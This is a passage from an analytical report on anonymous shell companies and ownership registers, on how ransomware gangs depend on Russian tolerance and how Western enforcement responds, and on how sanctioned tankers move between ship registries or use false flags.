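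The experiment counted firms rather than the companies they formed, so a large wholesaler counted the same as a lawyer working alone. A provider that asks for a passport may also fail to notice that it is forged, or that the customer is a stand-in like Lu Zhang. The results are much better evidence of where firms skip the most basic check than of how much crime passes through each country.

They shouldn't make anyone complacent about havens. A criminal needs only one provider to say yes, and 25 emails are an afternoon's work.

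### Good laws and bad practice

Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the emails with a database that scores 61 jurisdictions on their laws against secrecy and money laundering. By 2015, even the lowest scorer had better laws than most of the top scorers had in 1990. After years of pressure, offshore centres had overtaken most rich countries on paper.

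Places with better laws in 2010 also tended to have more careful providers. The researchers call the relationship relatively strong, but differences in law accounted for about 17% of the variation in how providers behaved (r² = 0.17). Much of the rest is explained by states having laws on paper that they don't apply in practice. The United States was by far the most important outlier, with firms that behaved much worse than its overall score would predict. British firms also did worse than their country's laws suggested, and worse than firms in Britain's overseas territories.

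Cost doesn't explain this, since poorer countries did better than rich ones. A more likely explanation is that the FATF and the United States pressured small havens, while nobody could put similar pressure on the United States. More than 180 countries, including the United States, had committed to the FATF's standards, so a list of those countries would not have shown which ones failed to apply them. An official who looked for anonymous companies in the places with the worst reputations would have missed the largest supplier the researchers found. A large country also has room for a lot of this business. The US Treasury expected Americans to form about 5 million new companies a year, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s CTA Exemption*.

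The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, though more firms refused the business outright. The two pools of firms were different, so practice may not have got worse, but there was no sign that it had improved after a decade of new laws.

### Ownership registers in Britain and the EU

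During that decade governments had turned to registers where companies declare their own beneficial owners. Britain has required companies to record theirs since 2016, and anyone can look them up online. For years nobody checked the entries, and Findley and colleagues noted that one listed owner was a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

Since 18 November 2025 directors and beneficial owners have had to prove their identity to the registrar, Companies House. A year later, 88.1% of companies had met the requirement, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). The first three directors convicted of acting without verification paid fines of between £80 and £307, which would not deter a money launderer. Companies House has also postponed checks on the people who file documents for companies until at least November 2027, according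 to Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan*. Verification should remove false identities such as Mr Christ, but it does less to stop real people from lending their names to others.

The EU told its members to create registers in 2015 and later opened them to the public. Campaigners value public access because outsiders can find what officials overlook or choose to ignore. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that in 2018 the group's Czech branch used Slovakia's register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

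In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in WM and Sovim that unrestricted public access to ownership registers violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The objection is serious, because a public register exposes the holdings of every honest owner along with the few that interest the police. The court ruled similarly in September 2026 against a Latvian law that published the names of all shareholders in public limited companies. Mondaq's *CJEU Judgment In The Jautiva Case* stresses that the judges objected to indiscriminate access, not to transparency itself. Police and banks can still see the data.

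New EU rules are meant to satisfy both sides. According to Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers*, journalists, campaign groups and academics now count as having a legitimate interest and should get access without linking a company to a crime. Governments had until 10 July 2026 to put this into law. On 25 September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 members, including Germany, France and Luxembourg, for missing the deadline or not reporting what they had done. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, found that some had since passed the law but still had no working way to apply for access.

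Greece changed its law shortly before access to its corporate ownership registry was due to widen, and outsiders now need a prosecutor's order to see it, according to Dnews' *Greece Keeps Journalists Locked Out of Corporate Ownership Registry*. Malta, a small country with a large offshore business, brought its new beneficial ownership rules into force on the day of the deadline, according to Mondaq's *Malta’s Beneficial Ownership Regime After Legal Notice 184 Of 2026*.

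### The American register

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, partly because the FATF had long pressed the United States to act. Companies had to give the Treasury the names and birth dates of anyone who owned at least 25% or had substantial control. Only law enforcement and, in limited cases, banks could see the database. Reporting began in 2024 and covered about 32 million companies.

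In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners. About 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, but they could leave out American owners, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The exemption became permanent in August 2026, and the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that officials would delete what Americans had already filed. By contrast, a company in the British Virgin Islands must generally report its beneficial owners to the registrar within 30 days, with a 10% threshold for beneficial ownership, according to Mondaq's *Beneficial Ownership Information In The British Virgin Islands*.

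The Treasury's main argument is that the change will ease the burden on small firms, saving them billions of dollars a year. It also says that collecting data on everybody gives the police little of value. Small-business groups called the reports intrusive and duplicative. Banks must still identify the owners of companies that open accounts, so some of the information will still be collected.

Critics reply that investigators can't know in advance which companies will matter. Two local prosecutors argued in a November lawsuit that without a register, investigators have to subpoena one bank after another and often get thin or wrong answers, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Exchange of tax information on request failed for much the same reason. Twenty states and the District of Columbia had already sued in October, arguing that a foreign company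 can now escape the remaining duty by setting up an American subsidiary, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*.

The reporting burden is real, because nearly all the companies that had to report were honest. But it could more easily justify a shorter form, or an exemption for the smallest firms, than an exemption for over 99.9% of the companies covered. Privacy is a weaker defence in the United States than in Europe, because the American database was never public.

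The plaintiffs want the courts to stop the deletion, which the Treasury plans to finish by February 2027, according to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. The Act is still law, so a future administration could bring back the duty to report, but it would have to collect some 15 million reports again if the deletion goes ahead.

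## How do ransomware groups depend on states that will not arrest them?

Anonymous companies help a ransomware gang hide its money, but its members also have to stay out of prison. Many of them live in Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens and seldom jails them for attacks on foreigners. Police elsewhere can still seize the gangs' servers, freeze their money and arrest members who travel. These methods helped break up some of the largest gangs. Victims paid over a quarter less in 2024 than in 2023, but payments hardly changed in 2025.

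Ransomware can disable the government of a small country. The CyberPeace Institute (2025), a non-profit in Geneva, reports that Costa Rica declared a state of emergency in May 2022 after two gangs, Conti and Hive, crippled its public administration.

### Who does what in an attack

The developers of a ransomware program usually leave the attacks to affiliates, who keep part of each ransom. *Lawless Cyberspace* (Rodeheffer, 2025) describes how Russian-speaking criminals came to specialise. An initial access broker breaks into a company's network and sells the access. The affiliate copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom for the key. If the company won't pay, the gang can publish the copies on its own website. Hosting firms rent out the servers, and "bulletproof" hosts ignore police complaints. Launderers turn the ransom from cryptocurrency into cash, which couriers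 in major Russian cities will deliver on demand.

Some gangs are run much like ordinary businesses. Leaked chats from the Conti gang show that it had recruiters, trainers and project managers (Nershi and Grossman, 2022, *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks*). Criminal forums also settle commercial disputes. In July 2025 an affiliate complained on one forum that the Qilin gang had not paid him for attacks on 14 victims. Qilin's representative accused the affiliate's associate of trying to steal its source code, and the forum's administrators closed the case without penalising the gang.

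People can do most of this work outside Russia. Police have arrested members of the LockBit gang in Israel, France, Britain and Canada. The CyberPeace Institute traced 1,157 internet addresses that 24 gangs had reportedly used, and found that the gangs relied most often on servers in the United States, Germany and Russia. The three most popular hosting companies were all based in the United States. A gang can use an American server until somebody reports it, and then rent another.

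The developers and leaders are harder to replace, since they keep a gang going for years and control its money. Western police often learn their names eventually, and from then on these people need a country that won't arrest them. The same is true of people who run bulletproof hosts or unlicensed exchanges, because they have to advertise to find customers. Some hosts have used territory that few or no governments recognise as a state, such as Transnistria in Moldova or the occupied Ukrainian region of Luhansk, where foreign police have nobody to ask for help.

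### Attacking foreigners and sparing Russians

A foreign prosecutor who wants to try someone living in Russia has to persuade the Russian police to act or wait for the suspect to leave. Russian police do arrest hackers. Lypko (2026), in *Arrest and Sentencing Disparities Across Russian-Speaking Threat Actors*, counted 2,490 convictions under Russia's computer-crime laws since 2014. The median sentence in the cases he studied was about 6.8 years, compared with about four years in the United States.

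About 70% of the arrests in Russia that reached the press involved Russian victims. For example, Russian police caught the Lurk gang after it stole 3 billion roubles (about $32 million) in an operation aimed at Russian banks. In Ukraine and the other former Soviet states, about 80% of such arrests involved foreign victims.

Most gangs therefore avoid victims in Russia and its neighbours, and some build this rule into their software. Nershi and Grossman reproduce a list of 17 keyboard settings that one piece of malware checked for, including Russian, Kazakh, Armenian and Syrian Arabic. The malware shut itself down if it found any of them on a computer.

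*Dark Covenant 3.0*, an October 2025 report by the security company Recorded Future, says that ransomware operators have also begun to forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, such as China, India and Brazil. Some attackers evidently ignore this rule, since gangs listed 100 victims in India on their websites in 2024, more than in any other Asian country.

### Tolerance, protection and state crime

A government can leave ransomware gangs alone, shield them from arrest in return for favours, or carry out the crimes itself. There is strong evidence that Russia tolerates these gangs, but patchier evidence that it actively protects them. North Korea is the clearest case of a state that steals for itself.

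Mikhail Matveev's case shows what tolerance can look like. The FBI had offered a $10 million reward for him. In December 2024, a court in Kaliningrad convicted him and sentenced him to 18 months of "restriction of freedom", which doesn't involve prison.

Recorded Future argues that Russia goes further and manages its cybercriminals, protecting those who are useful to the intelligence services and sacrificing the rest. Its main example is Cryptex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange that laundered ransoms. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the servers of Cryptex and two related services. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in roubles. By contrast, Recorded Future saw no Russian action against four members of Conti and its sister gang Trickbot whom the EU had put on its most-wanted list.

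The speed of the Cryptex arrests suggests that the police had been watching the exchange for some time and could have acted earlier. The arrests do not show why Russia treated Cryptex differently from Conti. Conti's members may have been useful to the intelligence services, or they may have bribed the right officials or fallen under another agency's jurisdiction. Recorded Future acknowledges that bribery and rivalry between agencies complicate its account, and calls the events it describes "indicators, not dispositive proof". Leaked chats also mention detentions that never reached the press, so the lack of public arrests does not prove that the police did nothing.

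The chats are more direct evidence of protection. According to Nershi and Grossman, the FSB, Russia's security service, asked Conti to hack a journalistic organisation, and the gang's leaders did so and passed on what they found. Another member discussed requests from Russia's foreign intelligence service for information about COVID-19. Stanford Internet Observatory's *New Paper* notes that members also believed the government gave them safe harbour.

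These messages are good evidence of what gang members told one another, but criminals have reasons to exaggerate their connections, because a friend in the FSB impresses recruits and discourages rivals. The claim that Conti's leader had FSB links comes partly from a remark by a malware developer in another gang's chats. The American government made a more formal accusation in 2019, when it imposed sanctions on the gang Evil Corp and said that its leader directly assisted Russia's cyber operations. His father-in-law is a veteran of the FSB's special forces. The leader has never stood trial, where a court could have tested the accusation.

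Nershi and Grossman also looked for political motives in the timing of attacks. They compiled a list of more than 4,000 victims in 102 countries from the websites where gangs post stolen data, covering May 2019 to May 2022. They compared Russia-based gangs with others before national elections in the United States, Canada, France, Italy, Germany and Britain. The two groups behaved similarly five or six months before a vote, according to SC Media's *Research bolsters evidence of potential connection between ransomware groups and Russian government*. Only the Russia-based gangs attacked more often as the election approached.

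The comparison makes it less likely that something affecting all gangs caused the increase. But three years contain only a few elections in each country, so one busy gang could strongly influence the result. Gangs also have less reason to publish data from victims who pay quickly, so the websites miss many of them. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone gave orders. Nershi and Grossman suggest that hackers whom the state hires before elections may use the same weaknesses to make money for themselves. If the state were giving Russia-based gangs extra resources, one might expect them to choose richer companies, but Nershi and Grossman found no sign of this.

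North Korea's government carries out thefts itself. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that North Korea took about $2 billion of the more than $3.4 billion in crypto-assets stolen in 2025 (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*). That $2 billion came from theft rather than ransomware, and was more than twice what ransomware gangs worldwide collected that year. Unlike North Korea, Russia could arrest its gangs without losing much government revenue.

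### How much ransomware comes from Russia?

The CyberPeace Institute tried to connect 290 ransomware groups to countries, using court decisions, police operations and research by other organisations. It found no usable evidence for 122 of them. Of the remaining 168, it linked 112 (67%) to Russia.

| Confidence in the link | Groups linked to any country | Groups linked to Russia | Russian share |
|---|---|---|---|
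| High | 22 | 11 | 50% |
| Medium | 41 | 27 | 66% |
| Low | 105 | 74 | 70% |
| Total | 168 | 112 | 67% |

Two-thirds of the Russian links are weak. The institute may assign a weak link because a gang writes good Russian or avoids victims in the former Soviet Union, and it counts a weak link to that region as a link to Russia. This makes the dataset unsuitable for testing whether Russian gangs spare neighbouring countries, because sparing them is part of the evidence that a gang is Russian. Russia still has the most links by a wide margin at every level of confidence. The institute also stresses that a link to a country does not imply a link to its government.

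Rodeheffer cites 2022 research finding that at least 75% of ransomware revenue went to people connected to the Russian-language underground. That group includes Ukrainians, Belarusians and others who work in Russian, so Russia's own share was presumably smaller.

### Who gets caught

Lypko works for Flare, a security company that sells information about cybercriminals. He compiled 387 public indictments and sanctions by Western governments between 2000 and 2026 and checked whether the people named had been caught. Authorities had caught 83 of the 266 Russians and 34 of the 49 Ukrainians.

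Russian protection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Ukraine doesn't extradite its citizens either, and most of the Ukrainians were arrested abroad. The table separates arrests at home from arrests abroad.

| Nationality | Named | Caught at home | Caught abroad | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 266 | 11 (4%) | 72 (27%) | 83 (31%) |
| Ukrainian | 49 | 7 (14%) | 27 (55%) | 34 (69%) |

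About three-quarters of the gap comes from arrests abroad. (Lypko elsewhere counts 36 arrested Ukrainians instead of 34, which hardly changes this.) Russian suspects may travel less because they know they are safe at home, in which case the haven still explains part of the gap. But Ukrainians can also enter the EU without a visa, and many have moved there since the invasion. The Russian total probably also includes more government hackers, whom Western countries often sanction without much hope of an arrest.

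Estonia better shows what a cooperative government can do. All 15 Estonians on the list were caught, 12 of them in Estonia.

Lypko's count covers only cases that became public, and it relies heavily on American ones. Prosecutors sometimes keep charges secret until they make an arrest, so the public record may miss suspects who are still free. Flare has a commercial interest in persuading companies that hackers are dangerous, but that interest doesn't obviously favour its main conclusion, that Russian impunity is real but narrower than people think.

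Ukraine's policy has changed. In July 2025 its security service and French police arrested the alleged administrator of XSS, a large criminal forum. Lypko thinks the authorities had probably been able to identify the administrator for years. Lypko also found 36 joint operations with Western agencies in Ukraine, 19 of them after 2022.

Of Russia's 27 cases of apparent cooperation, 18 came in early 2022, just before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That January, the FSB raided members of the notorious ransomware gang REvil. Many observers thought Moscow wanted leverage over Western governments. In October 2024, a St Petersburg court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison for offences involving payment cards and malware. Recorded Future, which dates the arrests to 2023, reports that the men received suspended sentences, but this leaves out the four prison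 terms. Russia never handed any of the men over to the United States.

### What works without Russia's help

European and American police began Operation Endgame in May 2024 to target the suppliers that ransomware gangs depend on. They seized servers that distributed malware, shut down laundering services and released videos that taunted suspects by name. In May 2025 they disrupted Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Its developers stayed free, and by the end of August they were openly advertising it again.

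LockBit suffered more lasting damage. In February 2024 a British-led operation took over its website and servers, and police later named the man they believed ran the gang. Its main rival, ALPHV, collapsed soon after the operation, when its leaders disappeared with money they owed an affiliate. Recorded Future thinks the loss of these two gangs was an important reason for the fall in ransom payments in 2024, since the newcomers couldn't match their scale.

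But Recorded Future counted at least 21 new affiliate programmes between May 2024 and September 2025. Gangs now trust strangers less and may demand a deposit of $5,000 from a new affiliate. This makes it harder for undercover police to join, but also harder for a gang to grow.

Western governments have also relied more on sanctions, which rose from 14% of the actions in Lypko's data before 2022 to 43% afterwards. When the United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian hosting company, in July 2025, the firm moved part of its network to companies in Serbia and Britain and kept taking payments through Russian systems. Russia had already arrested two of Aeza's executives that April, apparently because the company hosted a drug market that served Russians. Rival hosts offered to take Aeza's customers. The activity again shifted elsewhere, although some of Aeza's servers moved to countries where Western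 police could reach them.

Garantex, a Moscow cryptocurrency exchange, kept operating for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it in April 2022. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its servers, and the stablecoin issuer Tether froze about $28 million held there. Indian police arrested one of the exchange's alleged administrators while he was on holiday. Customers' balances soon reappeared at a new exchange called Grinex, which the United States sanctioned in August.

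A stablecoin issuer can freeze its coins wherever their owner lives. Even so, *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) reports that crypto-assets received by sanctioned people and organisations rose by 694% in a year. Much of that money had nothing to do with ransomware, since the total includes governments evading sanctions, but the increase does show that sanctioning people doesn't stop others from paying them.

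Arresting suspects when they travel abroad removes them from the business more reliably, at least until a government bargains for their release. In Lypko's data, 79% of arrests took place outside the suspect's own country. The longest sentence in the data was 27 years, which an American court gave to Roman Seleznev, who stole payment-card data. In August 2024 the United States sent him back to Russia in a prisoner exchange.

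### Are victims paying less?

Ransomware gangs lose their income if victims refuse to pay, wherever the gangs are based. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites Chainalysis's estimate that victims paid about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than the company's current figure of $892 million for 2024.

The comparison is misleading, though, because Chainalysis keeps finding more payments after it publishes its first estimate. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, slightly lower than its first estimate for 2025. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million, slightly more than in 2024. Payments were probably flat in 2025, after falling by 29% in 2024 from $1.25 billion.

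Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, but a gang can claim an attack that never happened or that another gang carried out. Recorded Future found that other gangs had already listed 90% of the victims named on one new group's website.

FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, used reports from financial institutions to count 1,512 ransomware incidents in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024, a fall of 2%. But gangs' websites listed more victims in 2024 than in any earlier year. The trend has also been uneven more recently. *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 19% more attacks in July 2026 than in June.

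Figures for how many victims pay also conflict. Chainalysis puts the share at 28% in 2025, down from 62.8% in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. But TechRadar also reports that the number of payments stayed roughly the same. With 50% more attacks, that would lower the share only to about 42% (62.8 ÷ 1.5). Either the number of payments fell considerably or Chainalysis calculated the two shares differently.

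In a survey by Sophos (2026), a company that sells security software, 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average for the past four years. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks surveyed. If only those victims paid, about 27% of all attacks ended in a payment (0.56 × 0.48), almost exactly Chainalysis's figure for 2025. The match may be a coincidence, but the two figures for the latest year are compatible. The surveys give much less support to the idea that victims suddenly stopped paying.

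Fewer victims may pay if they can restore their own files, and companies have become better at that. Governments can also forbid payment. Britain has proposed a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and since May 2025 Australia has required larger businesses to report any ransom payment within 72 hours. A ban weakens the gangs only if they believe victims will obey it. Until they do, a hospital with encrypted patient records may have to refuse to pay while its patients wait for care.

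### The agreements on cybercrime

The Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty with about 80 parties, requires members to outlaw computer crimes and help one another investigate them. If a member refuses to extradite a suspect because he is its citizen, it must, on request, submit the case to its own prosecutors. That rule would address the Russian problem fairly directly, but Russia never joined. It objected mainly to a provision that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if someone entitled to disclose the data consents.

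The United States brought together the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a loose group of countries and organizations, in 2021. By late 2024 it had almost 70 members, which share information about attacks and the accounts that receive ransoms. Dozens of them have pledged that their central governments will not pay ransoms. The pledge isn't legally binding, and Russia, Iran and North Korea are not members. The group is most useful for what its members can do on their own territory, such as monitoring cryptocurrency exchanges and helping victims recover.

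Russia led the campaign for the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. When the convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, Russia signed it and the United States did not. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and a signature alone would not oblige Russia to carry it out.

The UN convention has a similar rule for citizens whom a state will not extradite. If Russia ratifies it, American prosecutors could ask Russia to take up a case against a ransomware developer, and Russia would have to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Those prosecutors would still decide whether to bring charges, and a Russian court would choose the sentence, so an outcome like Matveev's could satisfy the treaty.

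Human rights groups and technology companies object to the convention for a different reason. Members must help one another collect electronic evidence of any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticism of the government. A state may refuse requests it considers politically motivated, but Russia could use the same exception to refuse a request about a ransomware gang.

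## How do countries sell ship flags, and what holds the registries to a standard?

The leaders of a ransomware gang can stay in Russia for years and still collect ransoms, but a merchant ship has to enter ports, often foreign ones, to earn money. Governments have used this need for port access to raise standards on ships whose flag countries barely supervise them. The method works much less well against tankers that carry sanctioned oil, because the countries at both ends of the voyage want the trade to continue.

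### Why every ship needs a flag

As the Lotus judgment noted, a ship on the high seas is normally subject only to its flag state's authority, so other countries' warships can't usually board it. Under Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, every state, including landlocked ones, sets its own conditions for registering ships. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that in return for its authority over a ship, the flag state must exercise effective control over matters such as safety and working conditions.

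Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but doesn't define one. In 1997 Guinea arrested the Saiga, a tanker that had been selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but it had a Cypriot owner, Scottish managers and a Ukrainian crew. Guinea argued that without a genuine link it did not have to accept Saint Vincent's claims on the ship's behalf. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999). It held that the link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot use its absence to challenge a registration.

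In 1986, governments tried to strengthen the rule with a UN convention that would have required a flag state or its citizens to take part in owning or crewing its ships, but the convention never came into force. Judge Tullio Treves, a member of the tribunal, called it "ill-fated" and noted that a series of the tribunal's early cases involved reflagged ships with only modest connections to their flag states.

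### What an open registry sells

In the 1920s, American shipowners registered passenger ships in Panama so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the Panamanian flag let American ships supply European allies despite the Neutrality Act. RUSI reports that the three leading open registries, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, now account for over 40% of the world's shipping capacity.

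The owner typically pays a fee to register and then an annual charge based on the ship's size. The Institute for Security Studies' *African ship registries* points out that the flag state takes on legal responsibility for the ship, which limits what other countries can do to it at sea. Owners also choose open registries for lower taxes, cheaper crews and less paperwork. The country earns income without needing a harbour or any sailors.

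A country doesn't need many officials to run a ship registry, because it can hire a company to do it. LISCR, which runs Liberia's registry, gives an address in Dulles, Virginia, in its *LEG 113 Meeting Summary* (2026). Intershipping Services, a firm in the United Arab Emirates, ran Gabon's until at least 2025, when Britain and the EU imposed sanctions on it for helping Russia sell energy. A contractor that earns money from each registration has little reason to turn ships away, and the country whose flag they fly takes the blame. Many small countries did not know that their contractors were registering tankers that evade sanctions, according to *Russia Is the Leading Flag for Shadow Fleet Tankers* (2026) by Windward, which sells ship-tracking data.

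Some registries sell shell companies along with the flag. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, counted 419 tankers with Greek beneficial owners that belonged on paper to companies in the Marshall Islands, and 404 to companies in Liberia. Each country registers ships and companies through a single body and discloses almost nothing about the companies.

Defenders of the large registries point to their safety records. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have long been on European port inspectors' white list of flags with few detained ships, though Panama's record has been weaker. Panama announced in 2025 that it would stop registering tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. A large registry can afford surveyors around the world, and it has thousands of respectable customers who might leave if its reputation fell. This is a good answer to the charge that open registries are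 necessarily unsafe, but it doesn't address complaints about taxes, wages or hidden owners.

### Inspectors in port

Under port state control, an inspector from the country a ship is visiting boards it and checks its certificates, then looks more closely at the equipment and crew if something seems wrong. If the defects are serious, the inspector can detain the ship until the owner repairs them. The owner loses money each day the ship is idle, regardless of the flag state's view.

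If only one port were strict, it would mostly drive bad ships to neighboring ports. European countries therefore agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982 to coordinate their inspections and share the results. A similar agreement, the Tokyo Memorandum, covers much of Asia and the Pacific.

The Paris group also rates flags. Its long-standing method counts a flag's inspections over three years, N, and treats a detention rate of 7% as the yardstick. The limits of the grey list are:

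0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. The limits allow for chance, which matters more when a flag has had few inspections.

| Inspections in three years | White list | Grey list | Black list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Impossible | 0–4 detentions | 5 or more |
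| 200 | 0–7 detentions | 8–20 | 21 or more |
| 2,000 | 0–120 detentions | 121–159 | 160 or more |

A new registry can't get on the white list until inspectors have inspected about 50 of its ships, even if they detain none. Inspectors visit ships with poorly rated flags more often. Under EU rules adopted in 2009, ports must also refuse entry to a ship with a black-listed flag if inspectors have detained the ship more than twice in three years. A registry's worst ships therefore cause trouble for its best customers, who have a reason to complain or move to a better flag.

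### A race to the middle

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found in her book *Flagging Standards* (2006) that many open registries had raised their standards, even though competition for shipowners might be expected to lower them. These registries had moved to a middle standard, still below that of the traditional maritime countries.

She attributes this to exclusion: outsiders kept poorly regulated ships away from something their owners wanted. Port inspectors could detain a ship or, eventually, refuse it entry. Trade unions could refuse to unload a ship whose crew lacked an acceptable contract. Fishing countries could refuse to buy the catch. In 1996, for example, the commission that manages Atlantic tuna told its members to ban imports of bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose ships were ignoring its limits. Panama joined the commission in 1998, and the members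 later lifted the ban.

The tuna case is persuasive because the penalty was specific and the response came soon after it. The wider pattern is harder to interpret because a registry can improve its record by expelling bad ships, which then join another registry without becoming any safer. The Paris group detained about 4% of the ships it inspected in 2024, compared with more than 9% in 2000, which is consistent with real improvement. But inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so these rates don't measure the condition of all ships. The rate has also risen gradually since the late 2010s.

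Size also affects how much a registry has to lose. Suppose each ship brings in $20,000 a year, and 100 dubious tankers that want a flag would bring in $2 million. A registry with 5,000 ships earns $100 million, so it would lose money by accepting the tankers if more than 2% of its existing customers left in response. A registry with 50 ships earns only $1 million, so it would come out ahead even if every existing customer left. The figures are invented, but this difference may explain why pressure could improve the large registries and still leave room for small ones with low standards.

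### How sanctioned tankers moved to smaller registries

The shadow fleet carries oil from countries such as Russia and Iran in defiance of sanctions, mostly in old tankers with obscure owners. It grew quickly after December 2022, when the G7 countries barred their shipping and insurance firms from handling Russian oil sold above a fixed price. According to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, the fleet moves nearly 70% of Russia's seaborne crude and earns the Kremlin an estimated $85 billion a year.

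Western sanctions on Russian oil do not bind countries such as Panama or Cameroon, so Western governments had to persuade them to cooperate. Panama has removed more than 650 ships from its registry since 2019, after diplomatic pressure. But a tanker can often get another flag within days. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, Gabon quickly registered them. Registries do not have to tell one another which ships they have rejected, and RUSI reports that only 13 registries belonged to a voluntary scheme for sharing this information.

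Brunila's *Flags of Deceit* measured these moves for 797 sanctioned ships in February 2026. Each ship's history counts once, divided among its flags, so a ship with three former flags and one current flag adds a third of a move to each former flag's departures. The table shows the totals for some of the main flags.

| Flag | Arrivals | Departures | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 4.4 | 69.8 | −65.4 |
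| Liberia | 38.2 | 94.8 | −56.6 |
| Malta | 1.4 | 50.4 | −49.0 |
| Gabon | 31.0 | 25.1 | +5.9 |
| Cameroon | 51.8 | 3.3 | +48.5 |
| Sierra Leone | 61.6 | 4.6 | +57.0 |
| Russia | 80.1 | 4.3 | +75.8 |
| Panama | 157.3 | 56.7 | +100.6 |

The ships have moved from some of the best-known registries to smaller ones and to Russia. Gabon seems to be a temporary flag for many of them, since almost as many ships left as arrived. Panama is an exception among the well-known registries, because it gained more of these ships than any other country. Some of that gain may be out of date, because the data list several "current" flags for many ships and don't record when a ship changed its flag.

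Cameroon is now trying to remove the tankers from its registry. On 26 May 2026 it expelled 38 that Windward had been tracking. These ships had changed flags 117 times in three years, or about once a year each. After the expulsion, 24 kept broadcasting Cameroon's flag without permission, five switched to Sierra Leone's flag, four to Equatorial Guinea's and two to Russia's.

Equatorial Guinea shows how quickly a replacement can appear. Windward found 38 sanctioned tankers under its flag, 36 of which had arrived in 2026. They made up 95% of the registry by tonnage. Windward could not work out who ran the registry. A Turkish company whose website claimed to represent it said its contract had been suspended.

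Elsayyad and Konrad's assumption that no new haven can open is even less realistic for flags than for tax. A poor country can quickly open a registry by signing a contract with a registry company, and a forger can issue fake registrations without the country's involvement.

### Invented registries

The Democratic Republic of the Congo complained in 2017 that about 73 ships were using its flag fraudulently, according to *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The fraud has since become more elaborate. In a statement of 25 November 2026, included in The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026), the IMO describes convincing websites, forged certificates and people who pose as representatives of a country's maritime administration.

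Some ships claim flags they cannot legally obtain. Eswatini has no registry and Malawi does not register foreign ships, yet ships have claimed both flags. In 2025 someone was promoting a registry for Matthew Island, which is uninhabited, in the South Pacific. The tanker Range Vale claimed the flag of landlocked Zimbabwe, which told the IMO that the certificates came from a fraudulent company. The tanker later switched to the flag of Sierra Leone and kept trading.

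The IMO listed about 550 falsely flagged ships at the end of the first quarter of 2026, up from 470 three months earlier, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026), which takes the 550 from a Windward report. The IMO's published figure for the spring is 529, which its Legal Committee noted in April. The 529 is probably lower because IMO staff had circulated it the month before the committee met, as the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* reports. By November the count was 587, according to Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026).

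The list covers all kinds of ships, including some with no link to Russia. It also depends on countries reporting the misuse of their flags, and a ship loses its "false flag" label when it registers somewhere new. The ships on it raise safety concerns as well as sanctions concerns, because 356 of the 529 had no classification society, the private body that checks whether a ship's hull and machinery are sound.

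Windward also reports that flag changes fell by 26% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with the quarter before. It attributes the fall to ships keeping one false identity for fear of seizure, and to several registries becoming stricter. The company has an interest in making evasion look complicated, and outsiders can't easily check how it counts, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a fall. Fewer flag changes wouldn't mean less fraud, because a tanker that keeps the same forged certificate all year never changes its flag.

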